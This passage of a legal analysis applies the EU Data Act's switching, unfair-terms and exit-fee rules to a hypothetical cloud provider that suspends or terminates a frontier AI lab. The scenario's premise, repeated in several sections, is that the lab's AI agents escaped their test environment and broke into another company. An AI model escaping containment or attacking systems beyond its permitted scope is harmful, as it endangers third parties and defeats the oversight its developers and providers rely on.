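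The 30-day retrieval period in Article 25 of the Data Act starts when a transition ends, so a customer that never asked to switch doesn't get one under that article. If a provider suspends a lab, the lab should therefore send a switching notice the same day, while it still has a contract.

Even that may not be quick enough, because terms like AWS's could let Northgate terminate for cause after 30 days or sooner, when a two-month notice period would still have at least a month to run. Under the Act, the contract remains applicable during the transition, but the Act does not specify what happens if the provider terminates before the transition begins. Calder would argue that terminating then is an obstacle to switching, which Article 23 forbids. Northgate would argue that it is using an existing right. Calder's argument is stronger if Northgate terminated because of the switching notice, and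 weaker if Northgate could point to a serious breach and would have terminated anyway.

### The duty to keep the service running during a switch

In variation (d), Calder gave notice that it was leaving, and Northgate then suspended it. During the transition, a provider must act with due care to maintain business continuity and must continue to provide the services under the contract. Calder would not have to show that Northgate suspended it as punishment for leaving, because these duties do not depend on the provider's motive.

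If Northgate suspends the run during the notice period, the continuity duty has not yet started, so Calder would rely on Article 23's ban on obstacles to switching and on Article 27. Article 27 requires everyone involved to cooperate in good faith so that the switch works and the service continues. Locking Calder out of its storage would be an obvious obstacle, because Calder could not copy its checkpoints. Stopping the chips is less clearly an obstacle, because Calder can leave without finishing the run on Northgate's machines.

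Once the transition has begun, Calder can argue directly that the contract promises it a working cluster and Northgate has switched it off. Northgate would reply that the same contract lets it suspend the service for security reasons, so a justified suspension is part of the service Calder agreed to. It could add that the Act requires a high level of security throughout the switch, and that Article 30(6) does not require a provider to compromise the security and integrity of its service.

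Northgate is probably right that a provider may suspend a switching customer in a real emergency. The Act puts no limit on how long a customer may extend the transition. If providers could never suspend during that time, a lab whose agents kept escaping could give notice, extend the transition by a year and keep its machines running, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

But the emergency justifies the shutdown only while it lasts. If Calder repairs its test environment in a week and Northgate keeps the cluster off until the switch is over, Northgate is no longer protecting its service and has probably breached the continuity duty. Northgate should also give Calder access to its stored files while the cluster is off, unless the agents could use that access to escape again.

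How Calder can enforce the duty depends on its contract with Northgate. Article 25 sets out what the contract must contain. If Northgate included the required clause, Calder can sue for breach of contract. If Northgate left it out, the omission infringes the Act, and Calder can complain to the authorities. Whether a court will treat the missing clause as part of the contract depends on national law.

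### Unfair terms and short notice

Article 13 is the only part of the Act that deals directly with termination by a supplier. It protects a business from unfair terms that another business has imposed on it. It presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the imposing party end the contract at unreasonably short notice, "except where there are serious grounds for so doing". A court must consider whether the customer could reasonably switch to a comparable service, and how much the termination would cost the customer. An unfair term does not bind the customer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force.

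Calder would have to meet several conditions before a court considered whether Northgate's notice was too short. Article 13 covers contracts signed after September 12, 2025. From September 2027, it will also cover older contracts that have no end date or run until at least January 2034. It will never cover a four-year contract that a lab signed in early 2025. The switching chapter has no such exception for older contracts.

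Calder must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed. A term that Northgate offered and Calder accepted without negotiating does not count as imposed, nor does one that the two companies amended together. If the parties dispute this, Northgate has to prove that it did not impose the term. A lab should therefore ask for a longer notice period even if it expects a refusal, and keep the emails. OpenAI could not use Article 13 against the suspension terms it negotiated with CoreWeave, but it would have no reason to, because those terms favour OpenAI.

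Article 13 covers cloud contracts only in part. It applies to terms about access to data and the use of data, and about liability and remedies for data-related obligations. The European Commission names cloud computing among the contracts in which such terms are common, but says the article does not cover terms with another purpose, such as the technical characteristics of a cloud service. A general clause, such as one on the contract's length, falls under Article 13 only as far as it concerns data.

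If Northgate uses a clause that lets it terminate Calder's contract, Calder loses access to its stored data, which Article 13 covers, and the rental of the chips, which Article 13 probably does not cover. If a court found the clause unfair, Northgate might have to keep Calder's files available for longer. Calder could argue that the clause cannot be split and that Northgate must therefore keep the whole service running, but the preamble excludes from Article 13 the parts of a contract unrelated to making data available.

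**Is danger a serious ground?** The Act does not define "serious ground". The EU's 1993 directive on unfair consumer terms uses almost the same words, so courts may borrow from cases about that directive. If agents used Northgate's machines to break into another company, that is very likely a serious ground, because Northgate could not be expected to let them continue through a notice period. A fear that the finished model will be dangerous is a weaker ground. Northgate has to justify the short notice as well as the termination, and if the model needs four more weeks of training before it could hurt anyone, Northgate has time to give some notice.

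Article 13 tests the term itself as well as the way Northgate used it. A clause that allows immediate termination for a serious security breach may therefore be safer for the provider than one like AWS's, which allows termination for any reason on 30 days' notice. The first clause looks harsher, but it has a serious ground built in, which AWS's lacks. Thirty days is enough for a small customer that can move in a week, but a court could find it unreasonably short for Calder, which needs about three months to move a training run.

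Northgate can also defend a clause by showing that it is normal in the industry, because a term is unfair only if it grossly deviates from good commercial practice. Competition law gives a dominant firm no such defence. Most large clouds have security clauses and many have short notice periods, so Calder should not expect a court to strike out either readily.

Other parts of Article 13 may help Calder more. A term is presumed unfair if it stops a customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. If Calder's contract copied AWS's rule that a customer terminated for cause loses its retrieval period, Calder would have an obvious basis for challenging that rule. The presumption has no exception for serious grounds, though Northgate could still try to show that the term was fair in the circumstances. A term is always unfair under Article 13 if it gives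 the party that imposed it the exclusive right to interpret the contract. A clause that makes the provider the only judge of what its usage policy forbids could fail for this reason, at least where that judgment determines whether the customer can access its data.

### The Commission's standard clauses

The Act required the Commission to recommend standard clauses for cloud contracts. The Commission approved a draft in November 2025, and its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* now offers the recommendation in the languages of the member states. *Standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the clauses as voluntary and suitable for every type of cloud service. They bind Northgate only if it puts them in the contract.

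The clauses go much further than the Act on termination. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025) allows a provider to give notice to terminate because the customer has broken the contract. But the customer can respond with a switching notice, and the contract then continues until the switch has succeeded, a court has ruled or the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional clause on non-renewal, if a fixed-term contract runs out before the customer has finished switching, the transition begins on the expiry date.

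The Commission's termination clauses add nothing on suspension. The explanatory notes say that a suspension may occur during a switch, and that the contract's general suspension clause then applies. This supports Northgate's reading of the continuity duty. It also means that a lab with these clauses in its contract could lose access to the provider's chips while the contract remains in force.

| What Northgate does | Under the Act alone | If the contract contains the Commission's clauses |
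|---|---|---|
| Lets the contract expire | No duty to renew | A transition starts on the expiry date, if the parties chose the optional clause |
| Terminates on 30 days' notice | No general ban, though Article 13 may protect access to data | Calder can ask to switch, and the contract continues until it has switched |
| Terminates immediately after a break-in | No general ban, and probably serious grounds for the short notice | Uncertain, because the contract may end before Calder can ask to switch |
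| Suspends Calder during the transition | Lawful while security requires it, but probably not for longer | The contract's own suspension clause applies |

The clauses may have some influence even on contracts that omit them. The European Commission expects courts to find them useful when deciding whether a term is unfair, and says dispute settlement bodies should take them into account. Calder could cite them as evidence of what a balanced contract looks like. A judge may answer that the clauses were written mainly to help smaller businesses, and a company spending $100 million a month could have asked for them.

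Another draft clause would stop a provider from changing the termination rules without the customer's agreement. If the provider did so anyway, the customer could leave at no extra cost, claim damages and ask a court to order the provider to continue the service as agreed. But the clause does not mention suspension, and it allows some changes for security reasons. Northgate might therefore be able to widen its suspension clause during the contract if it could show that the change benefited Calder's use of the service.

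### Is a reserved training cluster a data processing service?

The right to switch applies only to a "data processing service", which the Act defines as a digital service that gives a customer on-demand network access to a "shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". The customer must be able to obtain and release the resources quickly, with little effort or contact with the provider.

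Northgate could argue that Calder's cluster meets none of these criteria. Calder reserved a fixed number of chips for years, so its access is not on demand and the resources are not elastic. No other customer uses those chips. The two companies' engineers may have spent months setting the cluster up, which is more than minimal contact.

Calder would reply that the definition describes Northgate's cloud, not one customer's booking. According to the preamble, a pool is shared if many customers reach it through a common service, even though the provider processes each customer's work separately. The European Commission says the definition mirrors the usual definitions of cloud computing and covers infrastructure as a service, the rental of basic computing, storage and networking. If Calder starts and stops its machines with the same tools as Northgate's other customers, the reservation looks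 like a discount for committing early. CoreWeave's decision to comply with the Act also supports Calder's reading, though it doesn't settle the law.

Calder has the better argument if the cluster is a reserved part of a public cloud. Its argument is weaker if one customer takes over a whole site, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, because that resembles leasing a building full of equipment. Even then, Calder might store its checkpoints in an ordinary storage service that Northgate sells to everyone. That service would meet the definition on its own, so Calder could have a right to move its files without a right to a working cluster.

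**Custom-built services.** Article 31 relaxes the rules for a service if the provider built most of its main features, or all of its components, for one customer, and does not offer the service at broad commercial scale through its catalogue. A cluster built to Calder's specifications with an unusual network layout might qualify, but a large order of a standard product would not.

The exemption lifts the limits on switching charges and removes some technical duties, including the duty to help the customer reach a similar level of function on its new cloud. Article 25 still applies, including its notice period, transition period and continuity duty.

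Article 31 exempts a provider from the whole switching chapter only if it supplies a non-production version of a service, for testing and for a limited time. Early access to a new generation of chips might count. A training run on a finished commercial product does not count, even if Calder regards the model as an experiment, because the exemption depends on the service and not on how the customer uses it. Northgate must tell customers before they sign which duties do not apply. If it did not tell Calder, it will find it harder to claim an exemption later.

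### When a US lab is a customer in the Union

The Act covers providers that serve "customers in the Union", wherever the provider is based, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes. It defines a customer as a person or company that has a contract with the provider "with the objective of using" the service. Whether an AI developer counts as a customer therefore depends on who signed the contract and who uses the service.

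Suppose that Calder's American parent company had signed the contract. Selling models to Europeans would not make the parent a customer in the Union, because those Europeans are Calder's customers, not Northgate's. Renting a cluster in Finland would probably not be enough either. Elsewhere, the Act refers to data "held in the Union", which suggests that the drafters mentioned the location of data when they wanted it to count.

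In the case assumed here, a European company in Calder's group signed the contract, so the Act applies even if the chips are in Texas. Northgate's best objection would be that this company did nothing but sign, and that only the American parent uses the cluster. Calder can easily answer this if the European company employs some of the engineers who run the training. An American lab that signed for itself but has a large research office in Paris would have an arguable claim, but it could not be sure of winning, because the Act does not say whether a customer is "in" the Union because of its registered office, a branch or the place where it uses the service.

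### The Digital Omnibus has not changed these rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would relax some of the switching rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Council, which represents the member states, was still negotiating its text in July 2026, and that text could change again. The changes to the Data Act are not publicly known to have been adopted. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (June 29, 2026) describes a separate law with a similar name, which simplifies the rules on artificial intelligence.

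Adopting the proposal would probably make little difference to Northgate. The European Commission's *Digital package* describes exemptions for custom-made services and for small and mid-sized providers. The exemption for custom-made services would not apply to infrastructure services, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, and a rented cluster is an infrastructure service. The other exemption covers certain smaller companies' older contracts, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, and Northgate is not a small company. The Council's text would also state expressly that providers may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

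### Complaints, penalties and speed

Calder would complain to the national authority in the country where its European company is established. The authority in the country of Northgate's main EU establishment has the power to act against Northgate, so the two authorities may have to cooperate. If Northgate has no establishment in the EU, it must appoint a legal representative in a member state. Until it does, every member state's authority may act against it, though they cannot penalise it twice for the same facts.

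National penalties may include periodic payments until the provider complies. Authorities must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what the provider gained from it, and the provider's turnover in the EU. Data protection authorities can impose fines on the scale of the EU's privacy law, up to 4% of worldwide turnover, for infringements of some parts of the Act, but not of the chapters on switching and unfair terms.

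Enforcement is also new. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament had adopted its implementing law by April 2026, more than six months after the Act began to apply. A provider deciding this year whether to suspend a lab has few enforcement decisions to guide it, and would probably worry more about a competition fine than about enforcement of the Act.

Calder cares more about speed than about penalties. The Act gives customers access to certified dispute settlement bodies, which must decide within 90 days, but a decision binds Northgate only if both sides agreed beforehand to be bound. Ninety days is also far longer than the four weeks of training Calder had left. The preamble encourages authorities to use interim measures, though their power to do so depends on national law.

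A national court is the better choice if Calder mainly wants its files. Calder would have to show that it had a contract, that it asked to switch and that Northgate is withholding its data. A judge can understand that claim much faster than a dispute about market shares. A claim for access to working chips would be slower, because the judge would first have to decide whether the security risk was over.

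### What Calder can take from a half-finished run

A customer that switches can take its "exportable data" and its "digital assets". Exportable data means the customer's input and output data, including metadata from its use of the service. It excludes material covered by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. Digital assets are things such as applications and settings that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider.

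| Part of the run | Can Calder take it? |
|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints | Yes, as output of its use of the service |
| Training data it uploaded | Yes, though third parties' protected works may need a licence |
| Its own training code, and the containers that package it | Yes |
| Logs and measurements from the run | Mostly, except data that would expose Northgate's trade secrets or security weaknesses |
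| Northgate's own software for managing the cluster | No |
| Progress since the last checkpoint | No, unless Northgate lets Calder save it before stopping the machines |
| The chips, the network between them and the place in the queue | No |

The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are Calder's trade secrets, but this doesn't stop Calder from exporting them, because the exclusion protects only the provider and third parties.

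Training data is less simple because much of it may be text, images or video in which other people hold copyright, and a literal reading would exclude that material from the exportable data. Calder could still move the material as a digital asset if Calder has a licence that does not depend on Northgate. If Calder's right to use it is in dispute, Northgate might cite that as a reason to withhold it. Most labs will have a second copy of their data elsewhere, and a lab that doesn't should make one.

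Copying the files is quick. If Calder's model has a trillion weights and a checkpoint needs 14 bytes for each, the checkpoint is 14 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can copy in about 19 minutes. Ten petabytes of training video would take about nine days. Northgate would therefore find it hard to prove that it needed more than the ordinary 30 days to export the files.

Calder needs three months, mostly to find another cluster and make its software run well there. The Act gives Calder limited help with this. As an infrastructure provider, Northgate must take all reasonable measures to help Calder achieve comparable results on a similar service, for instance by supplying documentation and technical support. But Northgate does not have to develop new technology or rebuild Calder's system on another company's machines. If the only available cluster uses a different kind of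 chip, Calder has to rewrite its code itself.

The switching chapter gives Northgate no right to keep the checkpoints because it thinks the finished model would be dangerous. Article 30(6) protects the security of the service, so Northgate could refuse to open a connection that the escaped agents might use, but it could still send the files by another route. The Act lets companies restrict access to data from connected products, such as cars and machines, in some cases where people's health or safety is at stake, but it has no such exception for customers leaving a cloud. It does leave member states' powers over public security untouched, so a government could order Northgate to hold the files if its own law allowed it. Without such an order, Northgate would have to hand over the checkpoints to a customer that had properly asked to switch, even if it believed that the next provider would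 finish the model.

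## Exit fees and who pays when a contract ends early

From January 12, 2027, the Data Act bars cloud providers from charging a departing customer for moving its data. The ban will save a frontier lab very little, because the Act still allows a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early, and that penalty can be hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the data charge. The Act also doesn't settle who owes what when the provider ends the contract, so Northgate and Calder would have to look to their contract and to national law.

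### What Article 29 bans

The banned fee, which the Act calls a switching charge, is a charge for the work the Act requires of a provider when a customer leaves, including the egress fee for sending data out over the network. Since January 2024, Article 29 has limited switching charges to the costs directly linked to the switch, and the ban will replace that limit. A provider cannot avoid the ban by hiring a contractor to do the required work and passing on the bill. It may charge for extra help if the customer asked for it and agreed to the price in advance.

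Three other charges remain lawful:

| Charge | What Calder would be paying for | From January 12, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching charge | Sending its files to the next provider, and the help the Act requires | Banned |
| Standard service fee | Rent until the contract ends | Allowed |
| Early termination penalty | Leaving before the fixed term is over | Allowed if proportionate |
| Egress fee for parallel use | Moving data between Northgate and a second cloud while using both | Allowed, up to Northgate's cost |

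The last row comes from Article 34 of the European Union's regulation. Calder's bill may therefore depend on whether it is leaving Northgate or only adding a second cloud. Moving one service and keeping the rest can count as switching, but sending data back and forth every day is parallel use. The ban also does not cover the custom-built services that Article 31 exempts.

### How Google, AWS and Microsoft changed their fees

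The three largest providers stopped charging most departing customers long before the ban. Google announced free transfers on January 11, 2024, the day the Act entered into force, and AWS and Microsoft followed in March, according to the UK government's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. All three offers applied worldwide and probably cost the providers little. AWS said at the time that over 90% of its customers already paid nothing to transfer data out, because the first 100 gigabytes each month were free.

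Microsoft's and AWS's offers to cover exit fees come with conditions. Microsoft's *Free data transfer out to internet when leaving Azure* (2024) promised a credit only after the customer had moved its data and cancelled all its Azure subscriptions. In the UK, Microsoft has since agreed that a complete exit from a single Azure service qualifies, and to allow 180 days for the move instead of 60, according to its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice*. AWS waives the fee for a customer that moves all its data off AWS, or off one AWS service, and doesn't require the customer to close its account.

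However, AWS limits the waiver to accounts "in good standing". A lab that AWS had suspended for a security breach might not qualify, even though it is the customer most likely to need to leave quickly. The Data Act has no such condition, so a lab that properly asks to switch under the Act will not need the waiver once the ban begins.

The Act lets providers pass on their costs for data transfers in parallel use. *Introducing no-cost, multicloud Data Transfer Essentials for EU and U.K. customers* (Manfra, 2025) announced that Google would not charge for these transfers. The offer covers traffic between parts of the same organisation, so Calder could use it to send files to its own account on another cloud but not to deliver a model to a customer. Microsoft charges for these transfers at cost. AWS offers EU customers reduced rates for "eligible use cases" on request, according to its *Amazon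 EC2 On-Demand Pricing*.

### What it costs to move 20 petabytes

Suppose Calder has 20 petabytes of training data and other files on Northgate's cloud, and Northgate charges the same rates as Azure for transferring data out. Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* lists rates for Europe and North America that fall from 8.7 cents a gigabyte to 5 cents as the volume grows. The list stops at 500 terabytes a month, above which customers negotiate. If Calder paid 5 cents a gigabyte beyond that point, moving all its files would cost about $1 million. Moving just its latest checkpoint, which is 14 terabytes, would cost about $1,200.

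Suppose Calder chooses to leave with 24 months left on a contract that costs $100 million a month. It pays the normal rent during two months' notice and a one-month transition, which leaves 21 months, or $2.1 billion, of committed spending. The egress fee is about 0.05% of that.

Lydia Leong, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive in 2024 that egress fees were "a red herring" and that people who blamed them did not understand what leaving a cloud involves. She is right about a lab with a long contract. The fees matter more to a customer with a lot of data and no commitment, such as a video archive that pays by the month.

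### How large a penalty is proportionate?

The Act's preamble accepts "proportionate early termination penalties" in fixed-term contracts, but the Act does not say how to calculate one. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* found no other indication of what "proportionate" means. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the penalty as reasonable compensation, which suggests that it should be related to the provider's loss. Taylor Wessing warns that customers may have to repay early discounts or pay for part of the remaining term.

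Some providers charge the full contract price even if the customer leaves early. Under CoreWeave's addendum, a customer that uses its right to leave still owes the total price for the full term, including any prepaid sums. The addendum calls this proportionate because the price included a discount for committing to the term. Oracle's *EU Data Act Addendum* (2025) rules out switching charges but sets an early termination fee equal to all the remaining fees, unless the order says otherwise. Microsoft charges 35% for ending a five-year reservation of certain Azure machines.

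The choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose Calder is one year into a three-year contract and pays $100 million a month instead of $125 million because it committed to the full term. By the end of the notice and transition periods, it will have had the discount for 15 months.

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| All the remaining rent | $2.1 billion |
| 35% of the remaining rent | $735 million |
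| Repayment of the discount | $375 million |
| Rent lost if Northgate needs two months to find a new customer at the same price | $200 million |

CoreWeave's reason supports the third method but does little to support the first. A right to leave is of little use to a customer that owes the same amount whether it stays or goes. Calder could argue that such a penalty is a commercial obstacle to switching, which Article 23 forbids.

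Northgate would answer that it bought the chips for Calder and that chips lose value quickly. If it found a new customer after two months but could charge only $70 million a month, it would lose about $770 million over the 21 months. A court might well accept a penalty of that size if falling rents were foreseeable when the parties signed, but it would have more trouble accepting $2.1 billion, because Northgate can rent the cluster out again.

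A provider must also tell customers about any early termination penalty before they sign. DLA Piper (2025) treats this disclosure as a condition for charging the penalty, and says national law determines whether the penalty is valid. The same clause could therefore be valid in some member states but not others.

### When the provider ends the contract

If Northgate terminates the contract, Calder still has to move its 20 petabytes, and it is unclear whether the ban covers a move Calder did not choose. The ban applies to charges for "the actions mandated by this Regulation for switching", and under the Act switching begins with the customer's request. Northgate could argue that a customer it has expelled isn't switching. Calder would reply that Article 29 makes no exception based on why the customer is leaving, and that an unwanted move costs just as much. Northgate has the better reading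 if Calder never asked to switch. In variation (d), Calder asked before the cutoff, so it is protected. Otherwise, it can gain that protection by sending a switching notice while the contract is still running.

That notice could cost Calder more than the $1 million it saves. Under terms like CoreWeave's, it might turn a suspension, which Northgate would have to justify, into an early exit at Calder's expense. A suspended lab still has good reason to send notice quickly.

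Calder should therefore check the penalty clause before sending a notice. If it does send one, it should state that it is leaving because of the suspension and does not accept liability for the remaining rent. If Northgate has already given 30 days' notice of termination, Calder can also argue that Northgate stood to lose only 30 days of rent.

If Northgate ends the contract for its own reasons and Calder has not broken it, Northgate usually cannot claim an early termination penalty. The CoreWeave and Oracle clauses apply when the customer decides to leave, which Calder did not do. Calder may have a claim against Northgate for the cost of replacing the cluster, unless the contract let Northgate terminate without cause.

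If Northgate terminates because Calder's agents broke into another company, what Calder owes depends on the contract. Some contracts make all the remaining fees due at once when the customer is at fault, which would be $2.4 billion at the time of the cutoff. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is unreasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, and French judges can reduce a manifestly excessive penalty for breach whatever the contract says. If Northgate rented the cluster to someone else a month later for $110 million a month, it would struggle to show any loss beyond the month the cluster sat empty.

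Demanding the remaining payments could also damage Northgate's safety defence. If Northgate billed Calder for two years of rent while its own model team used the chips, it would profit twice from the cutoff. Northgate would look more sincere if it released Calder from those payments, or at least subtracted what it earned from the cluster.

A suspension raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The contract remains in force, and under cloud terms a suspended customer often still owes its charges. Calder would owe about $23 million for one week's rent on idle chips, far more than the egress fee. Calder could argue that a standard service fee pays for a service and that Northgate provided none. Northgate would respond that it kept the cluster reserved and that Calder caused the suspension, and the Act doesn't resolve the dispute.

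**Prepaid sums.** The Act's switching rules do not mention refunds either, so a customer's right to recover prepaid money also depends on the contract and national law. Suppose Calder had paid $600 million for six months in advance and Northgate terminated after two. If Calder was not at fault, it would have a strong claim to the other $400 million, because Northgate would be keeping payment for a service it had chosen not to supply. If Calder was at fault, Northgate might deduct its losses from the refund, and the contract might contain a term meant to let it keep the full $400 million.

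The timing of the refund could matter as much as the amount. Calder may need the $400 million as a deposit on another cluster, and a lawsuit to recover it could easily take longer than the useful life of the model it was meant to fund. A lab that prepays should therefore ask for a clause that requires the provider to refund the money within days if it terminates the contract, and to place any disputed amount with a third party.

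### What cheaper exit does to a safety cutoff

Making it cheaper for customers to leave should reduce Northgate's risk under competition law, because it is harder to show that a provider is dominant or that its service is indispensable when customers can leave more easily.

Free data transfer alone will not make switching much easier. The CMA still found switching rare in July 2025, more than a year after the largest providers began waiving exit fees, although some of its evidence probably predated the waivers. If leaving Northgate would cost Calder $200 million in engineering work and lost time, saving $1 million on egress fees would lower that cost by 0.5%.

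Lower exit costs also make a cutoff, or the threat of one, less effective. Suppose Northgate tells Calder to improve its test controls or lose its cluster. The work would delay Calder's model, costing Calder $50 million. Calder thinks Northgate is 30% likely to carry out the threat, and a cutoff would cost Calder $300 million. The expected loss from refusing is $90 million, so Calder does the work. If Calder could move easily enough that a cutoff would cost only $100 million, the expected loss would be $30 million, and it might refuse.

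Free data transfer leaves Calder far from that second case. It lowers the cost of the cutoff from $300 million to $299 million, and Calder still does the work. Most of the $300 million comes from the wait for another cluster, and exit-fee rules don't create spare chips at other providers. In variation (c), where three providers refuse Calder together, Calder would have nowhere to train even if it could move every file for free.

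Committed spending affects Northgate's leverage more than egress fees do. A lab that would owe $2.1 billion for leaving will accept a lot from its provider. But if Northgate ends the contract without claiming the remaining rent, it loses that leverage. If rents had fallen by 30% since Calder signed, termination would save Calder $720 million over 24 months, which might be worth more to it than the lost time. A suspension keeps Calder bound to the contract, so a provider that wants the lab to fix its controls has another reason to suspend rather than terminate.

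Low transfer fees matter most for the checkpoints. At Azure's list prices, Calder could send a 14-terabyte checkpoint to a second cloud every day for about $25,000 a month, plus storage. If Northgate then terminated the contract and withheld the files, Calder's model would be about three months late instead of five.
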